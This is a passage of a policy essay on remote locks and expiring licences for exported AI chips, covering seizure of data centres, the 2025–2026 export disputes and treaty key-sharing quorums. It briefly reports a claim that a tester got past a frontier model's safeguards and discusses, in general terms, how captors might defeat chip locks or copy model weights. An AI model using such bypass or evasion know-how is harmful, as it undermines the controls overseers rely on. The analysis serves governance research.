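| Licence at the time of seizure | Work left in the licences | Work from 50 days of unlocking | Total |
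| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One day | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 7.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Seven days | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 2.9 × 10²⁵ |
| No lock (50 days of free use) | – | – | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |

With a seven-day licence, most of what the captor gains in this period comes from permissions the owner signed. Unlocking would take about 118 days to contribute as much as those permissions. With a one-day licence, it would take about 45 days. A short licence is therefore the owner's best protection in the first weeks, and the strength of the lock matters more as time passes.

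The time the captor needs depends heavily on the unlocking rate. At 100 chips a day, reaching GPT-4's total from unlocked chips alone would take about 110 days. At ten a day it would take nearly a year, and at 1,000 a day about five weeks. If each chip has 10,000 blocks, unlocking 100 chips a day means defeating a million blocks a day. At one minute per block, that would take almost 700 machines running around the clock. This would be more feasible for a state with the money for such a factory than for a private project that had to keep one secret.

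A constant rate is probably unrealistic. The captor would learn from the first chips and speed up, or might unlock all of them within days by finding a shared design flaw or obtaining the signing key. The example shows what a lock achieves if the captor has to work through the chips one by one, which the embedded design is meant to ensure.

Some proposals would slow an unlicensed chip to 1 percent of its speed instead of stopping it. Ansari describes one from the research organization RAND. Chips this slow would hardly help a smuggler who has a few hundred of them, but 100,000 would do as much work as 1,000 at full speed, without anyone having to unlock them. In 50 days they would perform 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations. An owner worried mainly about seizure should therefore prefer chips that stop completely.

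Very short licences also have drawbacks. Renewing 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each takes a billion licences, so daily renewal would mean signing more than 11,000 every second. A break in communications longer than the licence would stop the legitimate operator's work. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, to give operators time to restore a connection or send the licences another way. The owner therefore has to decide in advance how many days of computing it is willing to lose to a captor.

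### What a locked cluster is still worth

A captor who never unlocks the AI chips in a data centre can still sell its ordinary processors, disks, network switches, power supplies and cooling equipment or use them elsewhere, because they need no licence. The locked chips probably have little salvage value, since their fast memory is in the same package as the processor and is hard to remove in working order. The site may be the most valuable part for a government that has its own chips but nowhere to run them, because a large electricity supply can take years to build.

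A captor could also study the design of the locked chips by taking them apart. That requires only a handful of chips, though, which a state could probably have bought or smuggled already, and manufacturing the chip takes far more than knowing its layout. The captor would learn most about the lock itself. If the chips used the main public-key design, the captor would not find the signing key but might find a weakness to exploit in the next seizure.

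Whoever seizes the chips can also bargain with them. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, 100,000 accelerators cost $3 billion, and the owner can make them work again by signing new licences. The owner might pay or make concessions to get them back, as Russia did for the uranium in Ukraine's warheads. The chips lose bargaining value as newer ones appear, and they lose all of it if the owner has destroyed the signing key.

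The greatest loss could be the model weights, the numbers that a neural network learns in training. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single portable drive. Locking the seized chips would not stop a captor from copying the weights and running them on other suitable chips, such as a few thousand unlocked accelerators at home. The captor would then have the product of a training run that might be many times larger than any he could do under the remaining licences.

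Encryption helps protect a model's weights if the owner keeps the keys elsewhere, but the weights must be decrypted inside the machines while the model is running, and a captor who arrives then may be able to access them. CNAS expects some of the same research to serve both purposes, since hardware that resists a hostile user can also protect weights from theft. Until such hardware exists, an owner that thinks a site might fall has to keep its most valuable models elsewhere or be sure that staff can erase them before soldiers reach the machines.

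## The dispute over remote control of exported chips, 2025–2026

Nobody appears to have built a lock that would stop a captured AI chip from working, but buyers, sellers and governments have argued since 2025 about who would control such a lock. Buyers fear that a foreign government could turn off computers they have paid for. The US government mostly fears smuggling, because chips sold legally to one country can end up in China. It has focused much less on the risk of a host government seizing a whole data centre.

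### China's questions about the H20

Nvidia made the H20, a chip for Chinese data centres, to comply with US export controls. In the summer of 2025, after Washington lifted its restrictions on H20 sales, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to ask whether the chips had a backdoor, a hidden way to bypass a device's security (PC Gamer, *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*). It also demanded documents (CPO Magazine, *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*). The agency's statement claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely (quoted in *Nvidia warns of disaster*).

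Nobody has publicly shown that the H20 can do this, but recent US proposals could have led Chinese officials to suspect it. In May, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill to track exported chips. In July, the White House called for the government to explore location checks on advanced chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

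China also had a commercial motive. Tan (2026) notes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that Beijing has pushed its technology companies to use Chinese chips. Accusing Nvidia served that policy whether or not the accusation was true.

Nvidia could not easily prove its denial. Even with the design documents, a suspicious buyer would have to check that the delivered chips match them, and an inspector could easily miss a circuit as small as one of Petrie's security blocks.

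A later US rule may have added to the suspicion. In January 2026 Washington began considering sales to China of the more powerful H200, on condition that an independent laboratory in the United States first tested its performance and security, according to *News and Updates* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls. The test may reassure American officials, but a wary Chinese buyer could see it as another opportunity for tampering.

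### Nvidia's refusal and its tracking software

David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, replied in August 2025 with a blog post rejecting kill switches of any kind. According to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*, he appeared to be addressing American lawmakers as well as answering Beijing.

Reber's main example was the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications but let the government obtain the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and Reber argued that the backdoor undermined users' confidence. The comparison is fair in that a licence system also depends on keys worth stealing. But Clipper was meant to let officials read private messages, while a lock can stop a chip without revealing what it computes.

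Nvidia also compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. This objection is harder to answer because it applies even if the buyer knows about the switch. Reber accepted tracking and maintenance software if it was optional and the user controlled it.

Nvidia has since made such software compulsory for some customers. On 30 November 2026 it announced that companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", must install its Fleet Intelligence software, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*. The software verifies the identity and location of chips for US government audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it covers more than 100,000 processors and that Nvidia will also inspect some sites in person. Nvidia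 has not disclosed any penalty for refusing. Earlier in November it had reportedly made monitoring a condition of official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

Political pressure probably explains much of the change. Nvidia made the announcement days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer questions in Congress. Members were demanding tighter controls after media reports linked Huang to a suspected Chinese spy. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that an industry group including Nvidia had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

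### What a location check can and cannot detect

One popular method of checking a chip's location measures how long the chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server at a known location sends a signal, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. Because the message must travel out and back, the chip can be at most 150 kilometres away for each millisecond the reply takes. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets an answer after five milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away and cannot be in China.

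A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer without extracting the secret that proves its identity. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* describes a test in which a start-up located an H100 to within 500 kilometres, using Google data centres as reference points. That is accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not from Singapore.

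Location checks do little against a host government that seizes a data centre, because the chips stay where they are supposed to be. If the government cuts the cables, the replies stop and the owner learns that something is wrong, but the chips keep running. The checks can also help trace chips that the government later moves and reconnects. To stop the chips from running, the owner would still need something like an expiring licence.

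### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location of exported advanced AI chips or monitor their inventories. Chip makers would have to report credible signs that chips had reached forbidden users, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The text Kellerman quotes would also let the department keep a record of where each chip is and who uses it.

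The bill could lead to a kill switch, though it does not require one. It requires the Commerce Department to study further safeguards against misuse, theft and diversion. Under the text quoted by Kellerman, if the secretary of commerce decides that an additional mechanism is needed, the department's head must develop requirements for fitting it to chips. If the clause survives in the final version, officials could use this power to demand remote disabling without returning to Congress. Eastland's sources said that negotiators had made only minimal changes to the bill.

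As of 4 December 2026 the bill was close to passing but not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it in March, and the Senate had put it in its version of the annual defence bill. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include it in the final package. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the measure has a good chance of becoming law. In November the Trump administration had discussed it with lawmakers but had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

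### Two AI models go dark

In June 2026 the US government cut off foreign users of two AI models without disabling any chips. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend access by any foreign national to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest and most powerful models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

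In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks the department probably relied on its power to impose an export licence requirement by letter, without public consultation. The department had used such letters before to block chip sales to China, but had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model. It is unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, so the House passed a bill in January to bring remote access under the export rules.

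The government and Anthropic disagreed about the reason. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had got past Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Both sides said they wanted to settle the matter quickly.

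Foreign politicians saw the order as a warning about dependence. Bracy, in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, quotes Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, as saying that a country relying on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a British member of parliament and former armed forces minister, said that British hospitals had been piloting the model. The European Commission had already proposed measures that month to strengthen Europe's chips, AI and cloud services, so the order added to an existing concern.

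### Renting or owning

The June order worked quickly because the models ran on machines that Anthropic controlled. A state's exposure to remote shutdown from abroad depends largely on what it rents and what it owns.

| How a state gets its AI computing | Who can cut it off | How quickly | What it keeps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses an American company's model online | The company, or Washington through the company | Hours | Nothing it can run itself |
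| Rents chips in a foreign data centre | The operator, or a government with power over it | Hours or days | Any models and data it has copied elsewhere |
| Owns unlocked chips on its own soil | Nobody remotely, though suppliers can refuse repairs and new chips | Years | Working chips, until they fail or become obsolete |
| Owns locked chips on its own soil | Whoever signs the licences | Days, depending on the licence | The building and data, but no working AI chips |

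Owning unlocked chips gives a state the most independence, but the state also needs a model to run on them. A government that had its own data centre but used Fable over the internet would still have lost access to Fable in June. It could avoid this by running a model with published weights or training its own.

An owner state has the opposite interest. If it keeps the chips at home and sells only access, no foreign government can seize them. The United States made a similar choice when it replaced its Jupiter missiles with submarines. The buyer would get computing power, but Washington could end the service as abruptly as it did in June.

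Renting also lets rivals use chips they could not buy. Tan describes a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 advanced Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre, and a $1.2 billion deal that gave the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 in Japan. Such rentals were legal when Tan wrote in May. Tan also reports the argument that Washington should leave them alone because it can cut off this access only once and would lose leverage by doing so early. In mid-November the Commerce Department moved against these rentals with a new rule on remote access. It also said it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

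### The terms of the Gulf chip deals

In November 2025 the US government let G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and Humain, a Saudi one, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Pietsch (2025) reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* that officials were still discussing these requirements with the companies at the time.

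G42 runs American chips in what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, developed with guidance from the US and UAE governments. According to Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica*, the company controls access to buildings and systems, screens staff, and continuously monitors and logs activity. These precautions make sense against thieves, spies and disloyal employees, but they protect much less against the UAE government, because its national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, controls G42.

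In July 2026 the United States loosened its chip export rules for the UAE. The Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets Emirati government agencies, including the defence ministry and the armed forces, receive advanced AI chips without a US export licence. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 are also exempt until 6 April 2027, and will stay exempt only if they become US companies or get fresh approval by then. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* also lists eight approved American companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI.

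The UAE got these terms partly for its help in the war against Iran. It had carried out dozens of air strikes and intercepted hundreds of missiles, according to the Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. This record shows why Washington trusts the government, but also that the chips will be in a country at risk of attack.

No publicly reported term in these deals provides for disabling the chips if the host government or an invader seizes them. Confidential terms might, but they could not rely on a lock to do it, because nobody has built one. The known safeguards are mostly meant to keep the chips and their computing power away from China. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* describes G42's measures as serving that purpose, and American officials have mostly focused on the same risk when discussing the UAE.

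The July rule also gives the host government less reason to seize chips, because it can buy them. The United States never offered to sell nuclear bombs to a NATO host. An Emirati government that wanted more computing power could still seize American companies' data centres. If G42 became American, Washington could give it legally binding orders, as it did with Anthropic in June. But the Emirati police could still reach G42's data centres, as the Turkish police could reach the American compound at Incirlik in 2016.

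### Chip-making machines and fighter aircraft

Suppliers may already be able to disable some other strategic equipment. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable the most advanced chip-making machines if China invaded Taiwan. ASML had reportedly told Dutch officials that it could do this remotely. The machines need regular servicing, so an invader would struggle to keep them running even if ASML did not disable them.

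TSMC has a reason to accept this arrangement, because it is aimed at an invader that threatens both Taiwan and the machines. It is much harder to persuade a host government to accept a lock meant to stop that government.

The European debate over the F-35 is about a supplier's power over an ally. In 2025 rumours spread that the United States could switch off the F-35s it had sold to other countries. Kellerman says no such switch exists, but quotes a Wired article by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman that explains the worry. A former US defence official told them that the fighters depend on a "kill chain" of maintenance, software updates and intelligence data that runs through the United States. Washington could withhold all of these. Several states that host American nuclear bombs have bought the F-35 to carry them, so the dependence extends to nuclear sharing.

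An ordinary AI chip depends much less on its supplier. Engineers may want software updates and spare parts, but a captured data centre could train models for a long time without them. Withholding support would therefore stop it only slowly, which is the best technical reason for building a lock into the chip.

### For and against the locks

Supporters argue that locks would let an owner state export chips to places it would otherwise refuse to supply. Without a way to control chips after delivery, a cautious government can only approve or block the sale. Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, made a similar case for monitoring in the UAE. He said that G42's system could give American policymakers confidence that nobody would misuse or divert the chips, according to Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*.

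The November restrictions on Southeast Asia support this argument. Honest buyers in Malaysia or Thailand might have kept easier access if Washington had trusted a device to stop diverted chips. The scale of smuggling also makes a blanket ban more tempting. Kellerman cites one estimate that smugglers took about 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024.

Earlier administrations had hesitated to send the UAE advanced chips for fear of leaks to China, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*. Washington granted access without any lock on the chips after the UAE had promised large investments and fought beside the United States. Locks may therefore matter most for buyers that Washington neither fully trusts nor urgently needs.

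The critics' main objection is that locks would give one state power over everybody else's computing. Jai Vipra, a technology policy researcher, made this case in 2024 in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*. Nearly all advanced AI chips rely on American technology, so the US government could unilaterally require locks as a condition of export. Vipra expects "function creep", in which a government gradually uses a tool for purposes beyond the original one. A lock justified by the risk of war could later help the government punish a competitor of a favoured company or win a trade dispute.

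Vipra also points out that other countries could not check whether the United States was making unlocked chips for itself. Vipra thinks rivals need some trust before they can agree on the hardware, while supporters hope that trustworthy hardware will help rivals reach agreements.

The June directive makes this criticism more persuasive. The government applied a power familiar from chip exports to something new, acting within hours and relying on facts that the company disputed. It may have had good reasons, but a foreign buyer could not have predicted the order or appealed against it before losing access.

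Critics also predict that locks would defeat their own purpose by driving buyers to rival suppliers. China is developing its own AI chips, and India, China and the European Union have supported an open chip-design standard so that they depend less on licensed technology. Tan warns that strict American rules on cloud computing could also push data centres in other countries towards Chinese chips.

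That shift would take time, because China currently has few AI chips to spare for export. The effect of locks is also hard to separate from that of other policies. China was already building up its chip industry in response to US export controls before any locked chips were offered. Buyers who cannot get American chips at all have even more reason to look elsewhere than buyers who are offered locked ones. The prediction is strongest for countries that can now buy unlocked chips freely and would lose that option.

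### Consent with and without a security guarantee

NATO's host states accepted PALs on weapons they had never owned and could not use unless the United States released them, so the locks enforced an existing limit. But a company or government that buys a chip expects to use it freely, and a lock would limit that freedom.

Nuclear sharing also gave the hosts a part in the nuclear planning of the United States, which had promised to defend them. France was not content to depend on Washington and built its own bomb. Chip buyers receive a much weaker promise of defense, if any. The UAE is a "Major Defense Partner" of the United States, but this status does not oblige Washington to defend it in the way the NATO treaty obliges it to defend its allies.

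Kennedy made the locks easier to accept by putting them on weapons for both US and allied forces. The Chip Security Act would apply only to exported chips, which is closer to what Holifield wanted in 1962. Washington could answer part of Vipra's objection by requiring the same controls in American data centres, but that would expose US industry to faults, stolen keys and misuse by a future government.

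A PAL also causes the host no trouble in peacetime, because nobody needs to use the bomb. A chip may run a hospital's software or a bank's fraud checks every day, and under a short licence it needs new permission every few days. Each renewal gives the issuer a chance to ask for something in return. NATO membership does not remove this risk, since the June order cut off users in Britain and France along with everyone else. A government considering locked chips therefore has good reason to demand a written list of the grounds on which Washington may refuse renewal.

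## Shared keys for pooled chips under a treaty

The United States alone controls the codes for its bombs in Europe. Rival states that pooled their chips under a treaty could hardly accept one state holding the only key, because that state could switch off the others' chips and keep licensing its own. So they would have to share the power to sign licences.

### A licence that needs several signatures

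Under quorum authorization, a licence is valid only if at least *k* of *n* key holders sign it. Most simply, each party has its own key, and the chip counts the valid signatures. Alternatively, the parties can split one private key into shares. For a quorum of two, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each party gets a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line and reveal the key, but a single point is compatible with every possible key. Larger quorums use curves that take more points to determine. In a working system, the parties would produce the signature jointly so that nobody ever held the whole key.

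Misusing the chips, for example for a training run that the treaty forbids, requires *k* parties to collude. Stopping the chips requires *n* − *k* + 1 parties to refuse to sign, which leaves one signature too few. These two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so raising *k* makes misuse harder but obstruction easier. The table shows the result for five key holders, one of which is the host state.

| Quorum | Parties that must collude to misuse the chips | Allies the host would need | Parties that must refuse to stop the chips |
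| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The host can already take the building, the power supply and the chips, so signatures may be all it lacks. The parties should therefore count the host together with any state that would probably sign for it. If that group has *b* of the *n* key holders, the quorum must be larger than *b*, or the group can license seized chips by itself. The quorum must also be no larger than *n* − *b*, or the group can block everyone else's lawful work. With five key holders and a host that has no allies, a quorum of two, three or four meets both conditions. If the host has one ally, only a quorum of three does, and if it has two, no quorum does.

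Suppose the five keyholders are two rival powers, one close ally of each, and a neutral host. With a quorum of three, the host and either side can license whatever they like, so both rivals would court the host, which is also the state best placed to seize the chips. A quorum of four requires a signature from each side, but it also lets either side shut down all the chips by withholding its signatures. Any rule that requires both sides' consent gives each side this veto.

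The parties could give the host country no key and require signatures from three of the four remaining keyholders. Each side would keep its veto, and the host could not help misuse the chips or hold up the work. But a country that supplied the land and electricity might want a say in how the others used the chips.

A very high quorum causes problems in ordinary times. If all five governments must sign, any one of them can delay a renewal until it gets its way in an unrelated trade dispute. Buyers already fear this kind of pressure from Washington, and a five-of-five rule would let any of the five governments apply it. Renewals would also be delayed if a government fell or missed a deadline.

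The parties also have to keep their keys in separate places, whereas the two keys for each Jupiter missile were at the same site. Each party should sign from its own territory and send only the finished licence to the data centre.

### What the published proposals provide

Most work on chip locks leaves open who should hold the keys. Petrie puts the question outside the scope of his embedded off-switch, though he mentions domestic regulators and the members of an international agreement as candidates. O'Gara and colleagues list licensing by several parties among their open research questions.

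*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that chips require periodic authorization from the "compute provider", so a supplier would hold the key rather than a group of states. A chip that failed to confirm its status, because of tampering, unauthorized relocation or an expired licence, could make itself inoperable. This licensing plan targets smuggled and stolen chips and does not cover a host government that takes over a site. Elsewhere the paper briefly suggests "joint off-switches" to let several states stop a dangerous project together, but it does not explain who would hold the keys.

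Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would export large quantities of the best AI chips only to states that an international agency had found to comply with safety and security rules. Later chips could have two kinds of lock. Under remote enforcement, a chip would slow down or stop without a continuing certificate from a "counterparty", which Belfield does not identify. Under multiparty control, the chips for a very large training run would start only after every party had approved the work, which he compares to "distributing a veto".

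Belfield designed these locks to discourage the diversion of chips to forbidden buyers, and he does not discuss seizure by a host government. His agreement could still punish a host by cutting off new chips, which would hurt more each year as the seized ones became obsolete. But it would stop the seized chips from running only if the counterparty was someone other than the host.

The most detailed rules for shared control come from work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) relies on a tamper-proof guard processor instead of embedded blocks. Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could set the processor's rules, which could require several states to approve a large training run. The processor would also block the chip unless the operator installed firmware updates regularly,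 for example every three months.

Three months is much too long if the main worry is seizure. In that time, the 100,000 chips in the earlier worked example could do about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly fifteen times what it took to train GPT-4. The interval is programmable, so the parties could shorten it, or they could add separate licences that last only days.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest a different quorum for each kind of decision:

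- All of a small group of major states would have to sign any change to the rules, which protects each of them against abuse.
- A majority could extend the existing rules when they were about to expire, so that one state could not hold the whole system hostage.
- For an operating licence, a signature from any one of the major states could be enough, so all of them would have to refuse before anyone's chips stopped.

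The last rule protects a user against political pressure but hardly at all against seizure. If the host or one of its allies is one of the major states, that state can license the captured chips by itself. Aarne and Petrie also describe the opposite arrangement, in which each bloc can disable much of the other's computing power. They do not expect blocs to do this often. The arrangement is meant to let a state that is falling behind bargain for the leader to slow down or share its technology.

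They also suggest making vetoes less disruptive by having chips always allow certain work, such as running models that the authorities had approved as safe, or any computation on a small enough cluster. A dispute between governments would then not shut down a hospital's software. But anyone who seized the chips could run the same work, so the allowance has to be too small or too restricted to support a large training run.

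*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a more traditional form of shared licensing. Members keep a common list of restricted countries, and chip exports to those countries in effect need a licence from an international authority. The licence controls where a chip goes but has no effect after delivery.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty with detailed rules for consolidating chips. Each party would have 120 days to find its large clusters, list them and move them into declared facilities. These facilities might, for example, have to be close enough for inspectors to reach within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. The parties would have to concentrate their chips in even fewer places if the treaty's coordinating body asked.

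These rules would make cheating easier to detect, but they would also leave each government with most of its country's AI chips at a few known sites. Because chips would mostly be pooled within each country, a government leaving the treaty would usually be taking over chips from its own companies, and other states could stop those chips only if they held some of the keys. Inspectors might also arrive too late to warn other states, since a government can quickly restrict access, as Turkey did in 2016 when it closed the airspace around Incirlik within hours of the coup attempt.

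### The Multilateral Force

NATO argued over a shared nuclear force in the 1960s. The Wilson Center explains that the United States had to work harder to convince its allies it would still defend them after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957 and developed missiles that could reach American cities. One result was a proposed Multilateral Force of twenty surface ships carrying Polaris nuclear missiles, with crews from several allied countries.

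Mixed-nationality crews on ships at sea would have guarded fairly well against seizure, since no one country's sailors would have had a ship to themselves. Deciding who could order the missiles fired was harder. Washington at first offered the allies a say in the use of nuclear weapons but left them to work out the formula, *Time* reported. In early 1963, Kennedy's guidelines for the negotiations included a committee that could order the missiles fired only by unanimous vote, according to Kustnetsov's *The Multilateral Force debates*.

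Unanimity gave every member, including the United States, a veto, so an ally that doubted American resolve had little reason to feel safer. According to Time, Under Secretary of State George Ball described a fleet over which the United States would keep its veto at first, but control would eventually pass to some form of executive body. The Harvard Crimson reported in 1964 that the West German defence minister, Kai-Uwe von Hassel, talked openly of persuading Washington to give up any special veto as soon as the force existed. West Germany expected to pay 40 percent of the cost.

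Without an American veto, however, the allies might have started a nuclear war that the United States did not want. Changing the quorum could not settle this, because the dispute was over whether an American signature should be required. France strongly opposed the plan and stayed out, and the force never came into being. Control over firing was only one of the plan's problems, but NATO's members could not settle it even as allies with a common enemy, and rivals pooling AI chips would start with less trust.

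Countries sharing keys to pooled chips would have more time to decide than a committee controlling nuclear missiles, which might have only minutes. A training run can usually wait a few days for another signature. But chips with short licences need a decision every few days, whereas a nuclear force needs one only in a crisis. A deadlock would therefore stop the chips from working, while a deadlock over missiles would leave them unfired, as they are on any other day.

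A state that supplied 40 percent of the chips might also refuse to settle for one key in five. If it held two of six keys and the quorum was four, it could misuse the chips with the help of two other parties, instead of the three it would need under a four-of-five rule. The parties have to count keys by the government that controls them, or they will overestimate how safe the quorum is.

### Stolen and lost keys

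Sharing keys protects against both theft and accidental loss, but a quorum that protects well against one can protect poorly against the other. In the table, each key is assumed to have a 5 percent chance of theft in a given year, and a separate 5 percent chance that its holder loses it for good, regardless of what happens to the other keys. These percentages are invented and serve only to compare the quorums.

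| Arrangement | Chance that thieves can sign a licence | Chance that the parties can no longer sign one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A single key | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 of 5 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 33,000 |
| 3 of 5 | 1 in 860 | 1 in 860 |
| 4 of 5 | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 44 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 4 |

Requiring all five keys is more likely to leave the chips permanently unusable than relying on a single key. Requiring any three of the five is much safer than a single key against both key theft and permanent lockout. But a host that already has one key needs to steal only two of the other four, and on these assumptions its chance of success is about 1 in 71. If four keys are required, it has to steal three, and the chance falls to about 1 in 2,100.

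The weakest assumption is that the governments' security would fail independently. Five governments that buy the same signing equipment share its flaws, and one good intelligence service may try to compromise all of them. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in different places to guard against loss. These help, but each copy gives a thief another target.

Replacing a stolen key may be impossible. Nobody can change the public key in chips of Petrie's main design, so chips already in use would keep accepting the thief's signatures. A flexHEG's firmware can be updated, but if every major state must sign the update, the state that stole the key can refuse. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state that secretly found a software flaw letting it evade the rules could likewise block the repair and become the only state not bound by them.

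The chipmaker could also add a hidden extra key. Aarne and Petrie propose examining a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand, in great detail. If a fraction *p* of all devices is sampled, the chance of catching at least one of *m* compromised devices is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*. At one in a thousand, that is 63 percent for 1,000 compromised devices and more than 99.99 percent for 10,000, provided that the inspectors can recognize a compromised device. Rivals who still distrust the factory could each build one of two guard processors and have the device lock if the processors' outputs differ. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might raise the cost of the security hardware from, say, 5 percent to 10 percent of the total.

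Parties may also destroy their keys on purpose to make seized chips useless. Under a quorum, this takes as many parties as blocking a licence, so any two could do it under a four-of-five rule. This is useful if the host has seized the site, but two governments could also make everyone's chips useless during a dispute, and the other three could not undo it.

### If the treaty collapses

When a treaty breaks down, the parties stop signing new licences, and the chips shut down as their existing ones expire. The other parties want this if the host has just seized the pool, but they may also have locked chips at home that they will need if the breakdown restarts a race to build more powerful AI. If one of five parties is the host and it defects, the other four can still license their own chips as long as the quorum is four or fewer. A five-of-five rule would let the host block those licences by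 refusing to sign.

The parties could agree in advance to release each member's chips if the treaty ends, but the licences for this are hard to prepare. Petrie's security blocks do not accept licences signed in advance, and unplugging a chip to move it erases its remaining allowance. A state that shipped its chips home would therefore need new signatures from governments it had just fallen out with. Under the earlier firmware design, the parties could sign and store exit licences in advance, but anyone who stole both the licences and the chips could use the chips.

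Locks can slow a treaty's collapse because, as Aarne and Petrie point out, no state can suddenly abandon rules that it has no power to rewrite. A state that makes its own chips can still leave gradually by producing unlocked ones, but the others would have time to react. Even so, they think an agreement that relies on verification alone would probably be more stable. If one side had secretly learned to defeat the locks, the other might need a long time to unlock its own chips, giving the cheating side a longer lead. With verification alone, the other side could respond as soon as it discovered the cheating.

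Aarne and Petrie also model when a state would stay in an agreement. In a simplified version of their model, keeping the current balance of power is worth 1, winning an AI race is worth 1.5, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. A state that defects first and has a 75 percent chance of winning can expect 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125, before allowing for catastrophe. It does better to stay if the race carries more than an 11 percent risk of catastrophe, which is close to the 10 percent they report. If seizing the pooled chips raised its chance of winning to 90 percent, it would do better to stay only if the risk exceeded 26 percent. Pooling chips can therefore make defection more tempting, unless the host state expects the locks to hold.

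The other parties might also attack a seized site. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, and recommend building large ones far from cities in case of attack. The threat may deter a host, but carrying it out could start a war, especially if the host has nuclear weapons. Licences that expire within days would give the parties time to try other pressure first.

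A treaty party that holds a key may break up, as the Soviet Union did in 1991, so the treaty would need a rule for which successor inherits the key. Without one, the government that held the signing equipment at the time would probably keep the key, as Moscow kept the Soviet launch codes.
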